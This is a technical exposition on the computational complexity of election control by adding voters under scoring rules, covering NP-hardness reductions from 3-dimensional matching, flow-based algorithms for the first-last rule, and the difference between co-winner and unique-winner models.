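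Conversely, suppose that p wins after the chair adds at most n + 2q ballots. The chair must have added at least one, because every h′ starts ahead of p. Each pool ballot puts either an element first or an h′ third, which raises that rival's score to (n + 2q)β + α + 2γ. Since p gains β per ballot, p can match this score only if the chair adds all n + 2q ballots.

The added ballots therefore have n + 2q first places and n + 2q third places, all held by rivals.

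- Elements can fill at most 3q of the first places, one each. At least n − q first places go to helpers h, and these are all different, since each h is first on only one pool ballot.
- The helpers h′ can fill at most n of the third places, one each. At least 2q third places go to helpers h, and each h is third on only two pool ballots, so at least q different ones are involved.

No h can be both first and third, and there are only n h's, so exactly n − q are first, exactly q are third, and every limit in the count is reached. Each of the q triples whose h is third must contribute both ballot 1 and ballot 2. Its h′ must also fill a third place, and ballot 4 would put its h first, so the chair must have used ballot 3. These q triples put elements in 3q first places, and no element is first twice, so they form a cover.

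Each h can get at most two third places because only two ballots in the pool rank it third. Under (100, 1, 1, 0, …, 0), the scores alone would allow 100.

#### Medal points in numbers

In the school example under (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0), n = 4 and q = 2, so the chair may add 8 of the 16 pool ballots. The cover is T2 and T3. The helpers of T1 are h1 and h1′, those of T2 are h2 and h2′, and so on.

| Candidates | Start | Gain from the 8 ballots | Final score |
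|---|---|---|---|
| p | 5 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 21 |
| The six elements | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| h2 and h3 | 18 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 |
| h1 and h4 | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| h1′, h2′, h3′ and h4′ | 20 | 1 | 21 |

If the chair tries T1 and T4 instead, ballot 3 of both triples puts z1 first, and z1 finishes with 24 points. Replacing one of these ballots does not help. Because the chair did not choose T2, the added ballots already include h2 > p > h2′. If the chair then replaces z1 > p > h4′ with z2 > p > h2′, h2′ is third twice and finishes with 22 points.

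Setting up the starting scores takes many ballots for such a small example. Each of the 14 rivals other than d can reach its starting score with 8 transfers, and each transfer takes 16 ballots because there are 16 candidates, for a total of 1,792 registered ballots. In general, the number of ballots is polynomial.

#### What happens when γ equals α or 0

If γ = α, the rule is 3-approval, which the chair can solve with a matching algorithm. The reduction must therefore give wrong answers on some instances, unless P = NP. One such instance is the school example without T3. T1, T2 and T4 contain no cover, because T2 is the only triple with z2, and neither of the other two completes it. The add limit is 3 + 4 = 7. Consider these seven ballots:

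- from T1: y1 > p > h1 and h1 > p > h1′
- from T2: x1 > p > h2, y2 > p > h2 and z2 > p > h2′
- from T4: x2 > p > h4 and h4 > p > h4′

Under 3-approval, p finishes with 10 points and no rival has more, so p wins without a cover. T1 and T4 are each only partly chosen, since h1 and h4 each have a first place and a third place. Under (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0), the same seven ballots bring p to 19 points, but h1 and h4 reach 20. In general, an h with both a first place and a third place beats p by min(α, 2γ) − γ, which is positive exactly when α > γ > 0.

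If γ = 0, third place earns no points, so the helpers h′ no longer limit the chair. The chair can add ballot 4 for every triple and then 2q more ballots that rank different elements first, whether or not a cover exists. Control by adding voters is easy for vectors (α, β, 0, …, 0).

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra use the NP-complete version of 3-dimensional matching in which every element is in exactly three triples. The reduction then has 9q + 2 candidates, a pool of 12q ballots and a limit of 5q added ballots. Each element and each h is in a scoring position on three pool ballots, and each h′ on two. Under 3-approval, choosing ballots from the same pool is an ordinary matching problem on a sparse graph.

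### Two unequal penalties

The vector (α1, …, α1, α5, 0) with α1 > α5 > 0 gives every place except the last two the same score. Its simplest example is (2, …, 2, 1, 0). Useful ballots give p the full α1 points and put a rival in each of the last two places. Relative to p, the rival in last place loses α1 points and the rival in second-to-last place loses only α1 − α5.

The reduction uses the same helpers, with last place in the role that first place had before and second-to-last place in the role of third place. For each triple (x, y, z), the pool contains four ballots, of which only the ends matter:

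1. … > h > x
2. … > h > y
3. … > h′ > z
4. … > h′ > h

The add limit is again n + 2q. Each rival other than the dummy starts with a lead over p:

- each element: α1
- each h: min(α1, 2(α1 − α5))
- each h′: α1 − α5

Here the chair must remove the rivals' leads, whereas under (α, β, γ, 0, …, 0) the chair had to keep the rivals within their room. The lead of each h is the smaller of α1 and 2(α1 − α5), so one last place or two second-to-last places are enough to remove it. A single second-to-last place is not enough, because it removes only α1 − α5, which is less than α1 since α5 > 0 and less than 2(α1 − α5) since α1 > α5.

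Given a cover, the chair adds ballots 1 to 3 for each triple in it and ballot 4 for each remaining triple. Every element is then last once and loses its lead. Each h′ is second-to-last once, and each h is either last once or second-to-last twice, so p wins.

Conversely, suppose that p wins after the chair adds at most n + 2q ballots. Each of the 3q elements must be ranked last on an added ballot, which takes at least 3q ballots of the first three kinds. The chair therefore adds at most n − q ballots of the fourth kind, and so omits ballot 4 for at least q triples.

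In any triple without ballot 4, h can lose points only through ballots 1 and 2, and it needs both, while h′ can lose points only through ballot 3. The chair has therefore added all three. If r triples are without ballot 4, the chair has added at least 3r + (n − r) = n + 2r ballots. The limit is n + 2q, so r is at most q. Since every element is last at least once, r must be exactly q. The chair has then reached the limit, and the only ballots with an element last are the 3q ballots of these q triples, so the q triples form a cover.

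Under (2, …, 2, 1, 0), the elements and the helpers h start 2 points ahead of p, and the helpers h′ start 1 point ahead. In the school example, the chair adds eight ballots for the cover T2 and T3. Relative to p, each element loses 2 points, h2 and h3 each lose 1 point on two ballots, h1 and h4 each lose 2 points, and each h′ loses 1. All the candidates except the dummy then tie.

Both boundaries of this pattern are easy rules. If α5 = 0, the rule is 2-veto, and a single second-to-last place is as damaging as a last place. Take the instance without T3 again, which has no cover and an add limit of 7. Under 2-veto, every rival except the dummy needs one veto, and the chair can provide them all with these ballots:

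- from T1: … > h1 > x1, … > h1 > y1 and … > h1′ > z1
- from T2: … > h2 > y2 and … > h2′ > z2
- from T4: … > h4 > x2 and … > h4′ > h4

Under (2, …, 2, 1, 0), the same choice leaves h2 one point ahead of p, because h2 is second-to-last once and never last.

If α5 = α1, the rule is veto, and second-to-last place carries no penalty. The helpers all start tied with p, and the chair can ignore them. The chair then needs only one ballot against each element, so p wins whenever every element appears in some triple, whether or not a cover exists.

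### Checking that no vector is missing

Each of the four proofs assumes that certain scores differ, so when two of those scores are equal, another proof or an algorithm is needed. The scores are in descending order, so this table divides the vectors of the form (α1, α2, α3, α4, …, α4, α5, 0) by whether neighbouring scores are equal or the first is greater. Every such vector, apart from the trivial one with all scores 0, falls in exactly one row.

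| Comparison of scores | Example | Control by adding voters | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| α4 = 0 and α3 = 0 | (2, 1, 0, …, 0) | Easy | Greedy choice with limited trial and error |
| α4 = 0 and α1 = α3 > 0 | 3-approval | Easy | Matching |
| α4 = 0 and α1 > α3 > 0 | (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0) | NP-complete | Helpers, p always second |
| α2 > α4 > 0 | (5, 3, 1, …, 1, 0) | NP-complete | One ballot per triple, y second |
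| α1 > α2 = α4 > α5 | (2, 1, …, 1, 0, 0) | NP-complete | One ballot per triple, y second-to-last |
| α1 = α4 > α5 > 0 | (2, …, 2, 1, 0) | NP-complete | Helpers, p never penalised |
| α1 = α4 > 0 and α5 = 0 | 2-veto | Easy | Edge cover |
| α1 = α4 = α5 > 0 | Veto | Easy | Greedy choice |
| α1 > α2 = α4 = α5 > 0 | (3, 1, …, 1, 0) | Easy only if α1 = 2α2 | Next section |

The first three rows cover α4 = 0, which means α5 = 0 too. The other six cover α4 > 0. The fourth row applies if α2 > α4. Otherwise α2 = α3 = α4, so only α1 and α5 can differ from α4, and the last five rows list the ways they can differ.

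A pure rule may pass through several rows while there are few candidates, but it eventually stays in one because it can then insert only more copies of the middle score. As in the previous section, a reduction can enlarge smaller instances past that point.

In the first eight rows, the answer depends only on the order of the scores, not their sizes. For example, (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0) and (1,000, 2, 1, 0, …, 0) are hard for the same reason, and the same four ballots per triple work for both. The last row is the only one where the answer depends on the actual values, as Hemaspaandra and colleagues point out.

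## Rules with one special top score and one special bottom score

The vectors still to classify are (α1, α2, …, α2, 0) with α1 > α2 > 0. As the decision tree showed, control by adding voters is easy for them only if α1 = 2α2.

Subtracting α2 from every score gives (α1 − α2, 0, …, 0, −α2). Each ballot therefore adds G = α1 − α2 (the gain) to its first candidate's score, subtracts L = α2 (the loss) from its last candidate's score, and leaves all other scores unchanged.

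| Rule | Gain G for first place | Loss L for last place | Control by adding voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, …, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | Easy |
| (3, 1, …, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | NP-complete |
| (3, 2, …, 2, 0) | 1 | 2 | NP-complete |

If G = L, the normalised vector is (2, 1, …, 1, 0), known as the first-last rule. Each ballot moves one point from its last candidate to its first. This leaves the sum of all scores unchanged, so the chair has to move points from rivals who have too many to rivals who have room for them. A network-flow algorithm solves this problem.

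### Ballots that rank p first or last

In this section, "b … a" stands for a ballot that ranks b first and a last. The order in between does not matter.

The chair never adds a ballot that ranks p last. A ballot that ranks p first and a last gains p two points on a and one on every other rival. A ballot that ranks b first and a last gains p one point on a, loses p one point to b, and changes nothing against the others. The first ballot is at least as good for p against every rival, so Hemaspaandra and colleagues add ballots that rank p first before adding any others.

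If the pool has at least k ballots that rank p first, the chair adds k of them, repeatedly picking the one whose last-place candidate currently has the highest score, and then checks whether p wins. If the pool has fewer than k such ballots, the chair adds them all and lowers k by the number added. Every remaining ballot then has rivals in both first and last place, so p's score is final.

Suppose the scores under (1, 0, …, 0, −1) are 3 for a, −1 for b, −2 for c and 0 for p, and the chair may add at most k = 3 ballots. Writing p … b for a ballot that ranks p first and b last, the pool has seven ballots: p … b, a … p, b … a, c … a twice, b … c and a … b. The chair discards a … p and adds p … b, which raises p to 1 and lowers b to −2. That leaves five ballots in the pool and a limit of 2. *Insight into Voting Problem Complexity Using Randomized Classes* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2022)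 uses this remaining problem as an example.

The scores always add up to 0, so a winner has at least 0 points. If p's score is negative at this stage, the answer is no.

### Moving points through a network

A flow network consists of nodes joined by directed edges. Each edge has a capacity, which is the most it can carry, and a cost per unit. Flow enters at a source and leaves at a sink, and at every other node the amount that enters equals the amount that leaves. Hemaspaandra and colleagues build the following network:

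- Each rival is a node.
- An edge runs from the source to each rival, with capacity equal to the rival's score and cost 0.
- An edge runs from each rival to the sink, with capacity equal to p's score and cost 0.
- An edge runs from a to b whenever the pool has ballots b … a, with capacity equal to the number of these ballots and cost 1.

Capacities cannot be negative, so the same number is first added to every score to make the lowest at least 0. Let S be the sum of the rivals' shifted scores. The chair can make p win exactly when the network has a flow of S units with cost at most k.

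A flow of S units fills every edge from the source, so each rival's node receives that rival's starting score. Each unit that travels from a to b corresponds to adding a ballot that ranks b first and a last. The flow from a rival's node to the sink equals the rival's final score, and the capacity of that edge limits this score to p's score. The cost of the flow is the number of ballots added.

Conversely, every winning choice of at most k ballots gives such a flow as long as no rival ends below 0 on the shifted scale. If a rival ends below 0, the chair can leave out a ballot that ranks that rival last. The rival then has at most 0 points, the candidate ranked first on that ballot loses a point, and p still wins.

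Minimum-cost flow is solvable in polynomial time. When the capacities are whole numbers, some minimum-cost flow also has only whole-number values, so the chair can add whole ballots.

### The instance with k = 2

After the preliminary step, the scores are 3 for a, −2 for b and c, and 1 for p. Adding 2 to each gives 5 for a, 0 for b and c, and 3 for p, so S = 5.

| Edge | Capacity | Cost per unit | Meaning |
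|---|---|---|---|
| source to a | 5 | 0 | a's starting score |
| source to b, source to c | 0 | 0 | starting scores of b and c |
| a to sink, b to sink, c to sink | 3 each | 0 | no rival may finish above p |
| a to b | 1 | 1 | ballot b … a |
| a to c | 2 | 1 | two ballots c … a |
| c to b | 1 | 1 | ballot b … c |
| b to a | 1 | 1 | ballot a … b |

All five units start at a, and only three can go straight to the sink. The other two must pass through b or c, each at a cost of at least 1, so every flow of value 5 has cost at least 2. One flow of cost 2 sends one unit through b and one through c, which means adding one ballot b … a and one ballot c … a. On the original scale, a and p then have 1 point each, and b and c have −1 each. With a limit of one added ballot, p could not win.

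Node c has capacity for both units, so adding the two ballots c … a also works. Adding any two of the three ballots that rank a last is enough for a tie, but not for a sole victory, the goal in a later section.

In this instance the chair could have just added ballots against the leader, but sometimes a point has to pass through another candidate. Suppose a has 2 points, c and p have 1 each, and b has −4, and the pool contains two ballots, c … a and b … c. Adding only c … a puts c ahead of p, and adding only b … c leaves a ahead. Adding both moves one point from a to c and another from c to b, so p wins. In the network, one unit flows from a through c to b at a cost of 2.

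Each ballot here has a direction, so Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra give each rival two vertices, one for its last places and one for its first places. Each ballot is then an edge between the two kinds of vertex, which makes the graph bipartite and rules out the odd cycles that made finding a matching harder under 3-approval. If the chair must add *exactly* k voters, which a later section covers, the question becomes whether such a graph has a perfect matching with a given number of marked edges. *Bipartite Exact Matching in P* (Du, 2026) presents a partly machine-checked proof that this problem is in P.

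### Hardness when first place gains more than last place loses

Now suppose α1 > 2α2, so that G > L. Hemaspaandra and colleagues reduce from 3-dimensional matching, with one helper candidate h and three pool ballots for each triple (x, y, z):

1. h … y
2. x … h
3. z … h

Every pool ballot ranks p in the middle, and the add limit is 3q. Registered ballots, constructed with a dummy candidate as in the earlier proofs, give these starting scores relative to p:

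- each element of Y: L
- each element of X and Z: −G
- each h: L − G + 1

The 1 in the score of h has to be an integer combination of the rule's scores, which is possible because α1 and α2 have no common factor. For example, under (7, 3, …, 3, 0), 1 = 7 − 2 × 3.

If a cover exists, the chair adds all three ballots for each of its q triples. Each element of Y is last once and each element of X and Z is first once, so all of them tie with p. The helper of each triple in the cover is first once and last twice, so its score becomes L − G + 1 + G − 2L = 1 − L, which is at most 0. The other helpers keep their starting scores, which are also at most 0 because G > L.

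Conversely, suppose that p wins after the chair adds at most 3q ballots. Every element of Y starts ahead of p, so the chair must have added at least one ballot of the first kind for each. These ballots put at least q different helpers first. A helper that is first once and last once finishes at 1, ahead of p, so each of these helpers needs two last places. Only two pool ballots rank a given helper last, so the chair must have added both.

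At least q triples therefore have three ballots each, and the limit allows no more than q, so there are exactly q. Their elements of Y are all different, because only q of the 3q ballots are of the first kind and each element of Y needs a ballot of that kind. No element of X or Z is ranked first twice, because it would then finish G points ahead of p. The q triples therefore form a cover.

The table shows how the score of a helper relative to p changes with the ballots added.

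| Rule | Start | First once | First once, last once | First once, last twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, …, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (5, 1, …, 1, 0) | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (7, 3, …, 3, 0) | 0 | 4 | 1 | −2 |

### Hardness when last place loses more than first place gains

If α2 < α1 < 2α2, then G < L, and a single last place more than cancels a first place. The reduction for this case turns the three ballots around:

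1. y … h
2. h … x
3. h … z

The add limit is again 3q. Relative to p, the starting scores are:

- each element of Y: −G
- each element of X and Z: L
- each h: min(0, L − 2G)

Adding the ballots of a cover makes every element tie with p. Each helper in the cover is ranked first twice and last once, which adds 2G − L to its score, so its final score is at most 0.

For the converse, every element of X and Z starts ahead of p and needs a last place, which takes at least 2q ballots of the last two kinds. Each of these ballots puts a helper first, and each helper is first on only two pool ballots, so the added ballots use at least q helpers. A helper with even one first place and no last place finishes ahead of p. If it starts at 0, it ends at G, and if it starts at L − 2G, it ends at L − G, which is positive because G < L. So the chair must also have added the ballot y … h for each of these helpers.

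The limit allows only q such ballots, so exactly q helpers are involved, and each is ranked first twice. The corresponding triples contain every element of X and Z once. No element of Y appears twice, because two first places would put it ahead of p by G. The triples therefore form a cover.

Reversing a vector and changing the sign of every score gives what Hemaspaandra and Schnoor call the dual rule. The dual of (3, 1, …, 1, 0) is (0, −1, …, −1, −3), which is equivalent to (3, 2, …, 2, 0). If a vector has G > L, its dual has G < L. The first-last rule is its own dual.

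### The school example under both kinds of rule

The school example has the triples T1 = (x1, y1, z1), T2 = (x1, y2, z2), T3 = (x2, y1, z1) and T4 = (x2, y2, z1), and its only cover is T2 and T3. Both reductions produce a pool of 12 ballots and a limit of 6. The table shows the scores relative to p when the chair adds the six ballots for T2 and T3.

| Candidates | (3, 1, …, 1, 0): start | Change | Final | (3, 2, …, 2, 0): start | Change | Final |
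|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, z1, z2 | −2 | +2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| y1, y2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| h2, h3 | 0 | +2 − 1 − 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 + 1 − 2 | 0 |
| h1, h4 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

All the rivals except the dummy tie with p under both rules.

Suppose the chair tries T1 and T4 instead. Under (3, 1, …, 1, 0), z1 is first twice and finishes 2 points ahead of p. Leaving out the ballot z1 … h4 ties z1 with p, but h4 is then last only once and finishes 1 point ahead. Under (3, 2, …, 2, 0), the ballots for T1 and T4 never rank z2 last, so z2 keeps its 2-point lead. Replacing the ballot h4 … z1 with h2 … z2 removes that lead but puts h2 ahead by 1. Lowering h2 would take a seventh ballot, y2 … h2, which would also put y2 first for the second time.

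### What goes wrong when gain and loss are equal

Both reductions give wrong answers for the first-last rule, where G = L = 1, but they fail in opposite ways.

In the reduction for G > L, each element of Y would start at 1, each element of X and Z at −1, and each helper at 1. These scores add up to q − 2q + n = n − q, where n is the number of triples. The pool ballots only move points among these rivals, so their total stays n − q. Whenever there are more than q triples, the total is positive, so at least one rival finishes ahead of p and the answer is no even if a cover exists.

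In the reduction for G < L, each element of X and Z would start at 1, and each element of Y and each helper at −1. Take the school example without T3, which has no cover. The chair can add five ballots:

- h1 … x1, h1 … z1 and y1 … h1
- h4 … x2
- h2 … z2

No rival finishes ahead of p, so p wins even though no cover exists. Helpers h2 and h4 each take one first place without needing a last place, so the chair can use only part of T2 and T4.

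### Why a flow cannot handle unequal amounts

Under (3, 1, …, 1, 0), a first place is worth two points more than a middle place and a last place one point less, so the flow would have to double on its way from a to b. The helpers depend on this imbalance, since a helper with a single first place needs two last places to tie with p again. In a network, the flow into a node equals the flow out, so a flow cannot force the chair to add both of the ballots that supply those last places.

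Flows that grow or shrink along the way are a known extension of the model, but they are much harder to find in whole numbers. Beygang, Engels and colleagues (2009) proved in *Integer Flow with Multipliers* that deciding whether a whole-number flow exists is NP-complete even if each node multiplies the flow by only 1 or 2. Their theorem shows why the flow algorithm does not extend to unequal gains and losses, but it doesn't settle the control problem, where every ballot under a given rule multiplies by the same amount.

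The problem is hard because the chair must add whole ballots. Consider the triples (x1, y1, z2), (x1, y2, z1), (x2, y1, z1) and (x2, y2, z2). Any two share an element, so there is no cover, and p cannot win under either reduction. But each element is in exactly two triples. If the chair could add half of each of the 12 ballots, the total would be 6, each element would get half a first or last place from each of its two triples, and everyone except the dummy would tie with p. A linear program can find such a fractional solution in polynomial time. Under the first-last rule, whole ballots are enough whenever fractions are.

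### Completing partial ballots

The possible-winner problem is to decide whether partial ballots can be completed so that p wins. Baumeister and Rothe proved that it is NP-complete even under the first-last rule, where a candidate gains as much from a first place as it loses from a last place.

The reason is that a partial ballot can leave a candidate's position completely open. Such a candidate can be first, in the middle or last, so their score from one ballot can vary by two points. Baumeister and Rothe use pairs of partial ballots that share an open candidate z:

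- Ballot A ranks y first and a filler candidate last, with z open.
- Ballot B ranks x first and y′ last, with z open.

The starting scores allow z only as many first places as last places. If z is first on A, it must be last on B. Then y is in the middle on A, x is first on B, and y′ is in the middle on B. If z is last on A, it can be first on B. Then y is first on A, x is in the middle on B, and y′ is last on B. Switching from the first arrangement to the second gives y one more point and gives x and y′ one fewer each, so a change of one point becomes a change of two, as in a network with a multiplier of 2.

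The reduction starts from the hitting set problem, which asks whether a limited number of elements can include at least one member of every set in a list. Each element has a chain of such pairs, one for each set, in which y′ from one pair serves as y in the next. Choosing an element gives the first y in its chain a last place on another ballot, so this y can be first on A without overtaking p. The same effect then repeats in every pair along the chain and frees one x in each. Each set also has a ballot on which one of its members' x candidates must be first, and only a freed x can be first there without overtaking p. The number of ballots available for starting chains is limited, so p can win exactly when the chosen elements include a member of every set.

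The problem becomes easy again if no rival's score can vary by more than one point per ballot. Kenig (2018), in *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences*, studied voters who sort the candidates into ranked groups, as with star ratings, but do not rank them within a group. Putting p at the top of its group on every ballot then never hurts p. With several groups, a rival in the top group gets 2 points or 1, a rival in the bottom group gets 1 or 0, and every other rival gets 1. With only one group, p is first and each rival gets 1 or 0. Kenig uses this to solve the problem for the first-last rule with a network flow.

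Manipulation is the special case in which some voters have complete ballots and the others have ranked nobody. The manipulators all put p first, so each rival can again lose at most one point per ballot. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor proved that manipulation is in P for every rule whose number of different scores stays bounded as candidates are added, including the first-last rule.

Voters may rank some of the candidates and leave the others completely open, as people do when they rank only the films they have seen. Chakraborty and Kolaitis (2020), in *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains*, proved that the possible-winner problem is still NP-complete on such ballots for every pure rule except plurality and veto. Their reductions leave at most two candidates open on any ballot.

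## Checking whether ties count as wins

So far, p has won whenever no rival scored higher. If the chair needs p to finish alone at the top, the answer for a particular election can change, but no scoring rule switches between easy and hard.

Let score(c) be candidate c's total over the registered and added ballots. In the co-winner model, p succeeds if score(p) ≥ score(c) for every rival c, while the unique-winner model requires score(p) > score(c). Any choice of ballots that makes p the sole winner also makes p a co-winner, so a "yes" in the unique-winner model implies a "yes" in the co-winner model. The converse fails even in an election without any voters, where all candidates tie at 0. With at least two candidates, the answer under the trivial rule is always yes in the co-winner model and always no in the unique-winner model.

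### Which papers use which model

Most early papers followed Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick in using the unique-winner model, in which a tie does not count as a win. Erdélyi and colleagues wrote in 2008 that most papers on control used this model, and *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (2010) adopted it as the default for that reason. Hemaspaandra and colleagues use the co-winner model, in which a tie does count, for the dichotomy theorem, and Hemaspaandra and Schnoor use it for deleting voters. By 2023, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra were calling the co-winner model standard.

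Some papers cover both the co-winner and sole-winner models. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) defines its problems for co-winners and then explains how to modify the definitions for sole winners. *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types* (Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2022) considers 22 types of control in each model, for the standard total of 44.

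The co-winner model is also called the nonunique-winner model, but papers differ on what the names mean in destructive control. In Carleton and colleagues' destructive unique-winner problem, the chair only has to stop a candidate from winning alone, while in their nonunique-winner problem the chair has to stop the candidate from winning at all. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* swaps the two names.

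### How the answer changes in the worked examples

In the first-last example from the previous section, adding any two of the three ballots that rank a last lowers a to 1 point, tying p. For p to win alone, a must fall to 0, which requires all three ballots. The final scores are then 1 for p, 0 for a and c, and −1 for b. So with a limit of two added voters, p can win in the co-winner model but not in the unique-winner model.

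The other worked examples for easy rules change in the same way:

| Rule | Fewest added ballots for a tie | Fewest for sole victory | Final scores with sole victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-approval | 2 | 4 | p 4; a, b and c 3; d 2 |
| 2-veto | 2 | 4 | p 2 vetoes; the others 3 |
| (3, 2, 0, …, 0) | 3 | 4 | p 10; a 9; c and d 6; b 4 |
| First-last rule | 2 | 3 | p 1; a and c 0; b −1 |

### Changing the algorithms

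Normalised scores are whole numbers, so p is strictly ahead of a rival exactly when p is ahead by at least 1 point. Each algorithm for an easy rule already limits how high a rival may finish, and for sole victory the chair lowers that limit by 1:

- Under 3-approval, each rival's capacity in the matching problem falls by 1.
- Under veto and 2-veto, each rival needs at least one more veto than p, so a rival that is level with p now needs one new veto instead of none.
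- Under (α, β, 0, …, 0), each rival's room falls by 1 point before the algorithm divides it by α or β and rounds down.
- Under the first-last rule, the edge from each rival to the sink has capacity score(p) − 1 instead of score(p).

In the 3-approval example, adding three ballots would bring p to 3 points. For p to win alone, the capacities are then 1 each for a, b and c, and 2 for d, so a b-matching has at most two edges, one fewer than needed. With four ballots, the capacities are 2 each for a, b and c, and 3 for d, and the four edges ab, ac, bd and cd fit.

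The shortcuts in these algorithms still work when ties don't count as wins. For example, the method for (α, β, 0, …, 0) exchanges second-place ballots for first-place ballots. This exchange never reduces p's margin over any rival, so p stays strictly ahead if it was strictly ahead before.

### Why the reductions aim at exact ties

In the hardness proofs, the starting scores make each element of the matching problem tie with p under the intended solution. In the Borda example with twelve candidates, z2 ties with p if the two added ballots form a cover, and finishes 5 points ahead if neither ballot's triple contains z2. If z2 started any higher, p would lose even with a cover, and if it started 5 or more points lower, p could win without one.

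These reductions do not work for sole victory unless they are changed. A cover makes the elements tie with p, and any other choice puts some rival ahead of p, so p never wins alone and the answer is always no.

In the reduction for vectors (α1, α2, …, α2, 0) with α1 > 2α2, a helper with one first place and one last place must finish ahead of p rather than tie with p. Each helper therefore starts at L − G + 1 instead of L − G, where G is again the gain from a first place and L the loss from a last place.

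The extra point is safe only because the scores are whole numbers. Since G is greater than L, G − L is at least 1, so a helper that appears on no added ballot is not ahead of p. Under (2.5, 1, …, 1, 0), however, G is 1.5 and L is 1, so every helper would start half a point ahead, and any triple outside the cover would make p lose. Normalising the vector to (5, 2, …, 2, 0) fixes this, because the helpers then start at 0. Starting them at min(0, 2L − G) also works, even for fractions, and mirrors the min(0, L − 2G) in the proof for α1 < 2α2.

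### Giving p a small head start

A reduction can be adapted to sole victory by lowering every rival's initial score by some δ > 0. If a cover exists, adding its ballots leaves every rival at least δ behind p, so p wins alone. For the converse, δ must be small enough that whenever the added ballots fail to make p a winner in the original election, some rival is ahead of p by at least δ. That rival then at least ties p in the new election, so p doesn't win alone.

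Lowering every rival's score by δ has the same effect as raising p's score by δ. If δ is the difference between two scores in the vector, raising p's score by δ takes only one more transfer of points from a dummy to p.

In the reduction that imitates 3-veto, a suitable gap is δ = α(3q+1) − α(m−2). If at most q ballots are added and they do not form a cover, they miss some element. In the original election, that element finishes at least N − V points ahead of p, where N is its score from a ballot whose triple omits it and V is its score from a ballot whose triple contains it. Since N is at least α(3q+1) and V is at most α(m−2), the lead is at least δ. The condition for using this reduction ensures that δ is positive.

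Under Borda with twelve candidates, seventh place earns 5 points and tenth place earns 2, so δ = 3. The transfer requires twelve registered ballots beyond the original 144. Measured from p's starting score, the six elements now start at 7, 8, 10, 11, 13 and 14 points. Adding the cover, T2 and T3, brings them all to 19, and p wins alone with 22. Adding T1 and T4 instead brings z2 to 24, so p loses.

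This election works in both the co-winner and unique-winner models. Without a cover, some element finishes at least 2 points ahead of p, so p is not even a co-winner. Under 3-veto, the smallest lead in a failed attempt is 1 and δ is also 1, so the starting scores must depend on the model. Each element must start one point ahead of p in the co-winner model and level with p in the unique-winner model.

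For the reduction that imitates 4-approval, δ = α4 − α(3q+1) works. Adding too few ballots leaves some element ahead by at least α1 − α(3q+1), and using an element twice leaves it ahead by at least δ. In the reductions for rules where only the end positions differ, the scores do not change as candidates are added, and δ = 1 works.

### Why the gap is not always 1

Normalised scores are whole numbers, so every positive lead is at least 1, and δ = 1 would give the right answer in every reduction. But moving a single point can take too many registered ballots.

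Suppose a rule gives 1/3, 1/5, 1/17 and 1/257 of a point for the first four places and nothing for the rest. The normalised scores are 21,845, 13,107, 3,855 and 255. The first three are multiples of 257, and 255 is 2 less than 257, so transfers that add up to exactly 1 normalised point must use the fourth-place score at least 128 times. If the rule also gives 1/65,537 for fifth place, the transfers must use that score at least 32,768 times. If it then gives 1/4,294,967,297 for sixth place, they must use that score at least about 2.1 billion times.

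A pure rule could insert the next fraction in this sequence each time the number of candidates doubles, from 8 to 16 to 32 and so on. A computer could still write down the scores in polynomial time, but the number of transfers needed to move one point would grow exponentially with the number of candidates. The gap α4 − α(3q+1) would still take only one transfer.

Pure rules with whole-number scores do not have this problem. Once a vector contains scores with no common factor, every longer vector contains them too, so the same combination of them always gives 1.

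### Why extra registered ballots are not enough

A co-winner instance can be converted directly into a sole-winner instance, without looking inside the proofs, if a few extra registered ballots can put p exactly one point further ahead of every rival. One more ballot for p does this under plurality. Under many other rules no set of ballots can do it, because the fixed total of points on each ballot limits which scores are possible, as it did under (2, 1, 0).

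Let T be that total, and suppose n extra ballots give each rival x points and p x + 1 points. With m candidates, the scores add up to mx + 1, which must equal nT. This is possible only if m and T have no common factor. Under 3-approval, T is 3. With five candidates, the ballots {p, a, b} and {p, c, d} give p 2 points and everyone else 1. With six candidates, 6x + 1 is never a multiple of 3, so no set of ballots works.

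Under the first-last rule (1, 0, …, 0, −1), the scores always add up to 0, as Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra note, so mx + 1 would have to be 0, which is impossible for an integer x. Under Borda, the conversion fails with three or more candidates. Larger leads are possible, but with three candidates the smallest equal lead over both rivals is 3 points, which would let p win alone even where a rival had been 2 points ahead.

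The hardness proofs avoid this obstacle with their dummy candidate, and the algorithms do so because they never need ballots that produce the lower limits. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor make a similar observation about deleting voters: their algorithms for that problem can start from scores that do not come from any set of votes.

### Where the line between easy and hard falls

With the changes above, the classification of pure scoring rules as easy or hard is the same in both models. Hemaspaandra and colleagues state their theorem only for co-winners. The extension to sole victory is derived here from their algorithms and reductions.

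Remarks about related problems support the same conclusion. In *Using Weighted Matching to Solve 2-Approval/Veto Control and Bribery*, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra write that their proofs are easy to modify for the unique-winner model, and they report the same remark from a 2021 study of control by Erdélyi and others. In one of Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra's examples, the chair may replace up to three of five voters under 2-approval, and p can reach at most 3 points, in a tie with a, so p wins only if ties count. For p to win alone, each of the three rivals could have at most 2 points. The four candidates would then have at most 9 points in total, but five ballots always give out 10.

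A hardness proof that counts ties as wins may need extra work to cover sole victory. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) proves that control by adding voters is computationally hard in both cases for a family of rules based on head-to-head contests, but the proof for sole victory needs a separate argument that the chair must still add the full number of voters.

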